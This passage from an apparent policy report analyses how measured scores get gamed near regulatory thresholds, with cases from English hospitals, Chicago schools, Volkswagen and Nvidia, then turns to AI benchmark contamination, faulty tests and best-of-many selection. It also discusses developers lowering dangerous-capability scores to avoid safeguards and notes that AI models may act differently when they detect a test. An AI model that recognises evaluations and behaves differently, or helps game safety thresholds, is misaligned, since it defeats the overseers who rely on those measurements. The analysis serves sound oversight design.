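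In the second setting, the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Harder selection then drives the goal towards its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is lighter, because a large error is then an even stronger sign of a low goal. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that a regulator judging the danger needs to know which cases have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

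Optimising a measure can do great damage even when its overall correlation with the goal is high. In a toy simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure underestimated this drift, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure achieved less than 2 per cent of the best possible satisfaction.

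For a developer choosing among 1,000 versions of a model, the main danger is a rare fault in the test. If one version scores zero on the weapons test because the marking software can't read its answer format, picking the lowest score will pick that version, even if nobody intended it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research into how common heavy tails are in practice, so a regulator can't yet look up which case applies. A sensible precaution is to retest any version selected for its score, using questions that weren't used to select it.

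### A basic model of gaming

A developer who changes a score deliberately usually does so because the benefit is greater than the cost. Suppose an honest test returns a model's true level *q*, and the trigger fires at a score of *t* or more. The developer gains *B* by staying below the threshold, and lowering the score by one point without changing the model's true level costs *c*. A model with a true level above *t* needs its score lowered by *q* − *t* points. This is worthwhile when *c*(*q* − *t*) < *B*, so the developers who game are those with

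*t* ≤ *q* < *t* + *B*/*c*.

Suppose models become dangerous at a level of 100 and the regulator sets the threshold there. Staying below it saves a developer $30 million in safeguards and delays. If lowering the score by one point without changing the model's true level costs $2 million, a developer can gain by lowering it by up to 15 points, so models with true levels up to 115 will score below the threshold. If each point costs $10 million, only models with true levels up to 103 will.

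The model predicts that the trigger will still catch the most dangerous cases, because their developers lose less by accepting the consequences than by avoiding them, and that it will miss only cases just above the critical level. The scores of the missed models should cluster just below 100, a pattern known as bunching that researchers have found around thresholds in other fields.

*c* includes engineers' time, any loss of performance that customers notice, and the expected penalty if an audit discovers the gaming. Pretraining loss may have a high *c* because a developer who deliberately worsened it would probably also get a worse product.

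The gain *B* depends on the action that the trigger requires, so a harsher action leads to more gaming. If crossing the threshold cost $60 million instead of $30 million, developers would gain by lowering the scores of models as high as 130 to below the threshold. Splitting the action into steps reduces the problem. If developers faced burdens of $10 million each at 90, 100 and 110, and lowering a score cost $2 million per point, none would gain by lowering a score by more than 5 points. This also supports having intermediate warning levels, although developers with harmless models between 90 and 100 would bear the first burden.

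In the model, developers know their true level, can control the score exactly and care only about money. A developer who is unsure of the final score would aim several points below the threshold, which makes gaming more expensive. Some developers won't game the score, and others will take a year or two to learn how.

### Moving the threshold in advance

A regulator who can predict gaming can allow for it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) shows how to do this for decisions such as school admissions. Its example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If schools selected pupils by this number, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

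Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and the Contestant sees it and may spend money or effort to change the features the Jury will examine. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the original features, so it chooses the rule that works best after the Contestant has responded.

In the weapons example, the solution is to lower the threshold by *B*/*c* = 15 points, from 100 to 85. A developer whose model is truly at 100 would then have to spend $30 million on gaming to save $30 million, so it would gain nothing. A developer at 99 would spend $28 million and gain $2 million. The trigger therefore fires for every model truly at or above 100 and for none below it.

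The shifted threshold is accurate only because developers with harmless models also game their scores. A harmless model at 95 scores below 85 only if its developer spends $20 million to lower the score. If the developer refuses on principle or doesn't know how, the model triggers a false alarm. The rule in effect penalises honest developers for not gaming the score.

The main conditions for Hardt and colleagues' method are that the regulator knows the costs of changing features and that these costs are "separable". In the simplest case, this means that each set of features has its own cost, and moving to a higher-cost set costs the difference. If costs can take any form, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for large problems.

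Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned a cost to changing each of 15 features, based on what a spammer would lose. For example, removing a link defeats the purpose of the message, while changing the number of words loses the spammer almost nothing. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were partly wrong and the spammers gamed only a little. However, they simulated the spammers' responses and describe their cost figures as rather arbitrary.

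*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced this setting and criticised the original method for assuming linear costs when the costs in the test were not linear. A classifier that ignored gaming was 81 per cent accurate on unmanipulated data but only about 54 per cent accurate, close to chance, once people responded. A method that anticipated the correct costs restored accuracy to about 80 per cent. A regulator can therefore recover most of the accuracy lost to gaming if it has a good estimate of the costs.

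Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the rule secret a robust solution. Details may leak, and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions.

### When gaming costs differ

One threshold can't be right for every developer if some can game the measurement more cheaply than others. Suppose a large company pays $2 million to lower its score by one point because it already has the staff and tools, while a small company pays $10 million. Both would save $30 million by staying below the threshold, and the critical level is still 100.

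| Threshold | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Misses from 100 to 115 | Misses from 100 to 103 |
| 97 | Misses from 100 to 112 | No errors |
| 90 | Misses from 100 to 105 | False alarms from 93 to 100 |
| 85 | No errors | False alarms from 88 to 100 |

Between 85 and 97, every threshold either lets through some of the large company's dangerous models or stops some of the small company's harmless ones, and most thresholds do both. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves this for a general two-group version of the problem. The errors always favour the group with lower costs, even when the decision-maker knows both groups' costs exactly. The paper's main example is the SAT, an American university admissions test, where richer applicants can pay for courses that raise their scores without making them better prepared for university.

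Subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs doesn't necessarily help it. Hu and colleagues found cases in which a subsidy improved the decision-maker's accuracy but left both groups worse off. Once the subsidised group can game the measure more easily, the decision-maker can set a stricter rule, and everyone has to spend more to satisfy it.

The proof requires a single rule for both groups. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could in principle set a different threshold for each. It would then have to estimate each company's costs, and every company would have a reason to claim that gaming is expensive for it, because a higher cost *c* means a more lenient threshold. If the regulator knows only that the cost is between $1 million and $10 million a point, the appropriate shift could be anywhere from 3 to 30 points.

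### Who pays for a stricter threshold

Moving the threshold to improve accuracy burdens people who deserved a favourable decision anyway. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define this social burden as the average effort or money that deserving people must spend to be accepted. They prove that any threshold more accurate than the one a regulator would choose without gaming also increases this burden. The proof assumes that looking better always takes more effort or money and that looking worse takes none.

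In the example where each point costs $2 million, developers whose models have true levels between 85 and 100 bear the cost. If those levels are evenly spread, the developers spend an average of $15 million each on making harmless models look more harmless. With one developer per point, the total is $225 million. A threshold of 90 would reduce the total to $100 million but would miss models between 100 and 105.

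Milli and colleagues illustrate the effect with 301,536 American credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the minimum score to guard against gaming therefore increases the burden on creditworthy black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The study used real scores and repayment data but assumed how hard it is to raise a score by one point.

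They recommend a compromise between ignoring gaming and maximising accuracy, and suggest moving the threshold gradually when people need time to learn how to game it. They mention romance novelists who shared tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations. A gradual shift suits lending, where each early mistake costs the lender a limited amount, but it is riskier for a weapons test, where one early miss could be extremely harmful. The cost rule favours a larger shift when misses are much worse than false alarms. Companies can also bear an unfair burden more easily than loan applicants can, but the regulator should still count that burden as part of the cost of a false alarm, particularly if it could drive small developers out of the market.

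### Unmeasured work, higher stakes and opposing incentives

Three results from economics extend the basic model. The first, from Holmström and Milgrom (1991), concerns people who divide their effort between tasks that are easy to measure and others that are hard to measure. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest, so a weak reward or none can be better. Teachers paid by their pupils' test results, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking. The case for a weak reward depends on people being willing to do some of the unmeasured work without one. If work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both.

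An AI company has a limited number of safety staff. If a trigger covers only questions about laboratory faults, the company has reason to assign its staff to that test and neglect the model's help with planning or buying materials. Overall safety could then get worse even if the score is accurate.

Frankel and Kartik's theory, as Hu and colleagues explain it, separates what a person would do without an incentive (the natural action) from the person's ability to game. As the stakes rise, differences in gaming ability account for more of the differences between scores, so the score is less informative about the natural action. This result depends on people differing in their ability to game. If every developer lowered its score by 10 points, the regulator could add the 10 points back.

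Suppose, as an invented example, that true levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that gaming adds an amount to each developer's score that is unrelated to the true level and has a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between score and true level is then 10/√(10² + 2²) = 0.98. If the stakes rise fivefold and gaming grows in proportion, its standard deviation rises to 10 points and the correlation falls to 0.71. A validation study done before the trigger existed would have measured the correlation without any gaming, so it would miss this fall. Linking a well-validated benchmark to a much larger penalty can therefore make it less valid.

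Lewis and Sappington showed that opposing incentives can make reports more honest. In their theory, a firm knows its costs better than the regulator does and normally has reason to exaggerate them to get a higher price. But if high costs also imply that the firm has less valuable opportunities elsewhere, exaggerating them weakens its claim to compensation for giving up those opportunities. The two incentives can partly cancel out, and a regulator can sometimes gain by creating the second one. For this to work, both must depend on the same private information and be roughly equal in strength.

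For an AI developer, a high score might require $30 million in safeguards but also qualify the model for government contracts worth $28 million. Staying below the threshold would then save only $2 million. If lowering the score costs $2 million a point, developers could profitably do so only for models within 1 point of the threshold, rather than 15. This works only if the company has to use the same configuration of the model for both purposes. If the contracts were worth $50 million, developers would inflate their scores instead.

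### Gaming and real improvement

A developer can lower a score by gaming the measurement or by real improvement, such as removing laboratory manuals from the training data. The basic model and the shifted threshold both treat an AI model's true level as fixed, so every change in the score counts as manipulation.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people divide their effort among activities such as studying and cheating, and an evaluator sees only the resulting scores. A person chooses whichever activities raise the final grade with the least effort. The evaluator can encourage studying only if no other mix of activities produces equally good scores for less effort. If copying raises homework marks but not exam marks, for example, giving more weight to the exam makes studying the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that whenever a rule that never penalizes higher scores can encourage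 the desired effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

For a trigger, gaming therefore has to cost more than real improvement. Suppose making a model less dangerous costs $3 million per point of its score, while gaming costs $2 million. Developers near the threshold will game. If the regulator raises the cost of gaming to $4 million, they will choose real improvement instead. With $30 million at stake, every developer with a model between 100 and 110 will make it safer, and those with models above 110 will accept the safeguards. Scores will still cluster just below 100, but the models with those scores will be harmless.

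Moving the threshold to 85 would be a mistake in this second case. The current threshold would not be missing any dangerous models, and developers would have to pay for up to 10 points of further improvement to models already below the critical level, or accept unnecessary safeguards.

A regulator can estimate the costs of gaming and of real improvement before announcing the trigger. It could hire one team to lower an existing model's score without reducing the help the model gives untrained people on a harmless stand-in task, and another to lower both the score and that help. Each team's cost per point would indicate whether developers are likely to game the measurement or improve the model, and how far above the threshold a score could be before gaming was no longer worth the money. The first team's result probably overestimates the cost of gaming, because developers know their own models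 better and will have longer to practise.

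## Detecting adaptation in hospital, school, car and chip data

Once a trigger is in force, a regulator can check whether scores bunch just on the favourable side of the threshold. Tax economists developed the bunching estimator to measure this.

### The bunching estimator

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At a kink, the slope of the incentive changes, as when a taxpayer pays a higher rate only on income above the line. At a notch, the level changes, so crossing the line brings the full consequence at once. Most decision triggers are notches. In the invented weapons test, a rise in a model's score from 59 to 60 per cent triggers the requirement for new safeguards.

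The estimator works in five steps.

1. Divide the scores into narrow bins and count the cases in each.
2. Mark off a window around the threshold, wide enough to include everyone who changed a score because of it.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window.
4. Extend the curve through the window to estimate what the counts would have been without the threshold.
5. Subtract these estimates from the actual counts.

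For the third step, researchers usually fit a polynomial. If *c_j* is the number of cases in bin *j* and *w_j* is the score there, they estimate

*c_j* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*w_j* + *β*₂*w_j*² + … + *γ_j* + *u_j*,

where *u_j* is random error and *γ_j* is zero outside the window. Inside the window, *γ_j* absorbs whatever the threshold did to the count, so those bins don't influence the curve.

Suppose the curve implies 20 models at each whole score from 55 to 64, but the data contain 32 at each score from 55 to 59 and 8 at each score from 60 to 64. There are 60 more models than expected below the threshold and 60 fewer above it. The simplest explanation is that developers lowered the scores of 60 models from above the threshold to below it.

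The method needs many cases. If the curve predicts five models just below a threshold and there are eight, chance would produce eight or more about 13 per cent of the time. Since only a few companies build the most advanced models, a regulator could wait years for enough scores to detect even widespread gaming this way.

The excess also depends on the curve, which nobody can observe inside the window. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2020) finds that the strength of people's response to an incentive can be estimated from a notch, but not from a kink if the underlying distribution can have any shape. A pile of cases at a kink might come from a strong response or from a natural lump in the distribution. *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist and Newey, 2017) makes the same criticism of the standard tax estimates.

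Predicting the response to a different rule is harder still. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied older Americans whose drug insurance became less generous once their annual spending reached a certain level. Several economic models reproduced the bunching of patients around that level about equally well, but predicted very different spending under other insurance contracts. A regulator who measures bunching at a threshold of 60 per cent therefore can't infer from that alone what developers would do if the threshold moved to 50.

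Above all, the estimator can't distinguish gaming from real change. An excess of ambulance journeys recorded at just under eight minutes could mean that crews drove faster or that someone altered the records. To find out which, researchers need a second measurement that would change only if the improvement were real.

### English ambulances and waiting lists

In 2001 the English health department began publishing annual star ratings for National Health Service organisations. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score, and a few key targets mattered most. Managers with poor ratings faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

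From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some still managed only 40 per cent. The target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. The target had not changed, so the improvement probably came from the new consequences of missing it.

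Some of the improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Without interference, the number of calls should fall gradually, if unevenly, as response times get longer. These services' records instead had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of responses between eight and nine, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified late arrivals as on time.

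Ambulance services had other ways to improve their figures, some of them legitimate. The rules were unclear about when the clock started. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also varied between services, from under 10 to over 50 per cent, and some patients in urgent need waited longer than less serious cases placed in the top category. There were strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, which made the average response faster but left rural patients waiting longer. Moving depots would leave no sign of falsification in the records, because the recorded times would be correct.

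Hospitals also had maximum waiting times for planned treatment. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks by another auditor at 41 organisations found errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. The worst harm came from neglecting care that the targets did not cover. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

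Reported waits nevertheless fell much further in England than in the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments did not publish star ratings. By March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. LSE, where Bevan works, calls the contrast with Wales a natural experiment and notes that waits rose there while they fell in England.

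The comparison supports a real effect, since falsification at the rates auditors found would hardly explain such a large difference. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, arguing that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine because no one audited the data systematically. The organisations supplied much of the data used to rate them, and the ministers who had set the targets had little reason to look for evidence against their own success. The only evidence of gaming came from scattered inquiries, which found it in 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations they examined.

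### The four-hour target in emergency departments

English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer than that. By the spring of 2004, 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had. Some of the gap may be due to patients misremembering. But doctors also reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some also put trolleys in hallways and called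 them beds to meet a separate limit on how long patients could wait on a trolley for a bed.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) tested whether the target helped patients, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the target required hospitals to deal with 95 per cent of patients in time. A hospital that missed it in a given week could be fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

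The number of patients leaving rose sharply just before four hours. The researchers estimated the pattern without the target by grouping visit lengths into ten-minute bins and fitting a curve that left out everything between 180 and 400 minutes. They chose the lower limit by eye and adjusted the upper one until the excess of departures before four hours equalled the shortage afterwards. They estimated that the target shortened visits in this range by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients who left before four hours only because of the target.

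Researchers checked for false records by looking at the last digit of each waiting time, since the ten digits should be about equally common in honest records. By this test, staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of the times. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, when they could have avoided fines and bad publicity by altering a few more records. Neither check provides much evidence about 2003, when the inspectors found the suspicious ambulance times.

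Measuring the effect on patients required another step. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If a hospital speeds up their treatment, the death rate among those who leave just before four hours will rise, even if the target harms nobody. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate to expect from this change in the mix of patients alone:

expected rate = *ρ* × (rate for patients who would have left in time anyway) + (1 − *ρ*) × (rate for patients the target moved),

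where *ρ* is the share who would have left in time anyway. Both rates are estimates of what would have happened without the target. Suppose *ρ* is 0.7 and the two rates are 2 and 4 per cent. The expected rate is 2.6 per cent, so an actual rate of 2.3 per cent would mean that the target had prevented some deaths.

In the real data, the death rate within 30 days was about 0.4 percentage points (14 per cent) lower than expected. Over a year the reduction was about 3 per cent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* puts this at about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

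The target also distorted medical decisions. Admissions to hospital wards rose by 4.6 percentage points, but patients received no more procedures and did not stay significantly longer. Many of these admissions were apparently made just to meet the target. They helped to raise treatment costs by about 5 per cent, which works out at $43,000 for each year of life saved if the benefit lasted only a year and there were no later costs.

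The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have saved the lives. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses in which waiting times fell most. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about as much as at other times. A bunching estimate alone could not have separated the two responses, because quicker treatment and unnecessary admissions both add to the same spike.

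The result depends on the assumption that the patients whom hospitals moved were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. They were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance, but had slightly worse medical histories. If they were also sicker in ways missing from the data, the study underestimates the number of lives saved. The study also compares departments with the target to otherwise identical departments without it, so it can't isolate the effect of the extra staff and computer systems of the early 2000s.

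Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, discusses consistent evidence from another study. Jones and colleagues analysed two years of complete English records and found that waits far beyond four hours were associated with more deaths among admitted patients. When Black wrote, NHS England was planning to abolish the four-hour target, which critics had called arbitrary and unrelated to patients' health.

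### Chicago's schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, gave American teachers strong reasons to raise test scores. It required states to test pupils every year, rate schools by the results and intervene in those that did not improve enough. Ratings depended heavily on the share of pupils who passed, and raising a pupil's score did not increase that share unless it moved the pupil from failing to passing.

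Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago pupils who took a test after its stakes rose with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Pupils in the middle of the range made clear gains in reading and mathematics, while the weakest pupils did not. The pattern also varied with the difficulty of the pass mark, which suggests that teachers gave more attention to pupils close to it. This response was lawful, and the pupils who gained had learned something, but a school's pass rate could rise while the children furthest behind got no extra help.

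In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for outright cheating by teachers and administrators in the same city. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000. Their method combines two kinds of evidence, neither of which is convincing alone.

One is an unusually large rise in a class's scores that disappears the following year. If *r*₁ is the class's rank for gains this year, from 0 to 1, and *r*₂ is the same pupils' rank next year, the measure is

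*r*₁² + (1 − *r*₂)².

An average class, with both ranks at 0.5, scores 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. Pupils of an excellent teacher may also gain a lot in one year, but they should keep more of that gain.

The other kind of evidence is a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher who alters answer sheets in a hurry may give many pupils the same answers to a run of questions. Jacob and Levitt looked for the block of identical answers least likely to have occurred by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their earlier and later scores. They also checked whether answers agreed too closely, whether the agreement was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

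In honest classes, unusual changes in scores are almost unrelated to unusual answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 classes have the most unusual score changes and 50 have the most unusual answers. Only two or three classes should be in both groups by chance. If 30 are, most of them need another explanation. With a more careful version of this reasoning, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year. When they altered answers themselves to test the method, it missed many moderate cases. It also can't detect a teacher who allows extra time.

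Few studies of gaming have been confirmed as directly as *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002). In the spring of 2002, Chicago's school district let Jacob and Levitt test their method by retesting more than 100 classes under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged for likely cheating, while the classes it had not flagged kept their gains.

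Teachers' cheating also varied with its difficulty and benefits, much as the basic model of gaming predicts. After Chicago raised the stakes in 1996, mainly for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. It was rarer in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to alter two tests, and in classes with more pupils whose scores did not count. But detected cheating occurred in only a small minority of classes, and Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that accountability had raised achievement.

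### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators in the United States tested new cars for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, by running them through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

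The laboratory results gave no sign of cheating, because clean cars and cheating cars both passed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, on real roads with portable equipment. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and the Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly met the limit in both settings, so ordinary differences between roads and laboratories could not explain the Volkswagens' higher emissions on the road.

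Volkswagen had begun selling the cars in 2008, and the engineers published their results in May 2014. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found emissions still too high. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained why. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. The software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

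The road test exposed the cheating because the software could not detect that it was a test. Advanced AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so it is useful to measure them a second time under ordinary conditions.

### American export rules on AI chips

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips useful for training advanced AI. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

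Nvidia's A100 chip exceeded the performance threshold, with a score of 4,992, and exactly met the threshold for data exchange speed. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either figure enough. It sold China the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the newer H100, also exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, but its processing performance was nearly 16,000, more than three times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

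Nvidia's response was lawful and public. News organisations reported the A800 about a month after the rule appeared, but the government did not close the gap until October 2023. It then dropped the exchange speed criterion and added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a performance of at least 4,800 now needed a licence whatever its exchange speed. Many weaker chips also came under control, with one lower limit set at a performance of 2,400 and another at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

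Nvidia then designed the H20, with a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both limits. A single product this close to two thresholds is good evidence of adaptation, even without a curve. The H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power and was much worse for training. But it read memory faster than the standard H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a trained model produces answers. The new rule therefore slowed the training of models in China more than their use.

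In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or exchange speeds. That summer it agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 it went further and began to consider applications case by case for chips with a performance below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, which is stronger than the H20 and H800. The January change reflected a different policy on what China should be able to buy, so it doesn't show that the earlier measures failed.

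### How the responses compare

| Response | Lawful? | Effect on the rule's purpose | What exposed it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance services alter recorded times | No, if staff did it deliberately | Defeated it for the altered calls | Spike at eight minutes | About a year after the target began to count for ratings |
| Hospitals treat patients sooner but admit more | Yes | Served it, at extra cost | Bunching combined with death records | About 14 years |
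| Schools concentrate on pupils near the pass mark | Yes | Served it for some pupils only | Comparison with earlier pupils | Eight years to publication |
| Teachers alter answers | No | Defeated it in those classes | Answer patterns, then a retest | About six years after the stakes rose |
| Volkswagen detects the test | No | Defeated it | Measurements on the road | About six years to the road results, seven to the admission |
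| Nvidia lowers a chip's exchange speed | Yes | Largely defeated it | Published specifications | About a month |

Whether a response was lawful is a poor guide to how much it damaged the rule. Nvidia complied fully and still sold China chips well suited to training, while the teachers who cheated affected a small share of classes. Legality matters more for the remedy, because a regulator can punish falsified records under existing rules but can stop a lawful response only by changing the measure, which took the US government a year.

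People discovered secret responses by comparing the official score with a measurement that those under pressure did not control, such as a retest or a drive on the road. Outsiders made the discovery in both Chicago and the Volkswagen case. Regulators could have ordered both checks from the start, and neither was expensive compared with the harm it revealed.

The four-hour target worked better than its critics expected because an emergency department can't shorten a visit without making at least some treatment decisions sooner. Some of those decisions were poor, but enough patients got help sooner to reduce deaths. By contrast, altering an ambulance record does nothing for the patient, and reducing the speed at which A800 chips exchange data only partly reduced their value for AI training.

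## How AI test scores get distorted

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised an emissions test. A regulator therefore has to consider the model's behaviour as well as its developer's.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use a simple formula for a model's score:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*.

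Here *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. Adding questions near the best models' level raises *B* and reduces the noise, but it does not remove the bias. If leaked answers add 6 points to a model's score, they will add about 6 points again when someone repeats the test.

### Training on test items

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on large amounts of public text and code that may include the benchmark.

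SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard test of AI coding. For each problem, a model receives a bug report from a real open-source project and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which had created the set in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it.

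OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems for which each model could reproduce these details, so it is unclear how much the scores were inflated.

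GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem statement did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems make up 6.2 per cent of the set, while the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Contamination on this scale could therefore account for differences that people were treating as progress.

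### Faulty test cases

OpenAI's audit also found faults in the tests themselves, which, unlike contamination, mostly lower scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, such as a function name that the problem statement did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the statement, and 5.1 per cent had other faults.

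The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score about 84 per cent.

The two problems also interact, because faulty tests can turn a small amount of memorised material into a visible advantage. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that has memorised the name will pass, while an equally capable model that has never seen the fix will probably fail.

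In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the 731), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

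Some of these faults raise scores, because tests that check too little can let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. Without those tasks, the share with faults that tend to make models fail is about 25 per cent by the engineers' count and 23 per cent by the agents'. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, which is fairly close to both estimates.

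The best model had scored 80.3 per cent, which would be impossible if a quarter of the tasks were truly unsolvable. Models must therefore have passed some of these tasks by guessing what the tests checked for, reproducing a memorised fix or finding the fix somewhere.

### Publishing the best result

A developer can also raise its published score by testing many versions and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

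Some developers privately tested several unreleased versions of their models and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over about the same period. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores turns random noise into upward bias. If *N* equally good versions have scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the highest score exceeds the true value by about 1.5*σ* on average when *N* is 10, 1.9*σ* when it is 20 and 2.2*σ* when it is 50.

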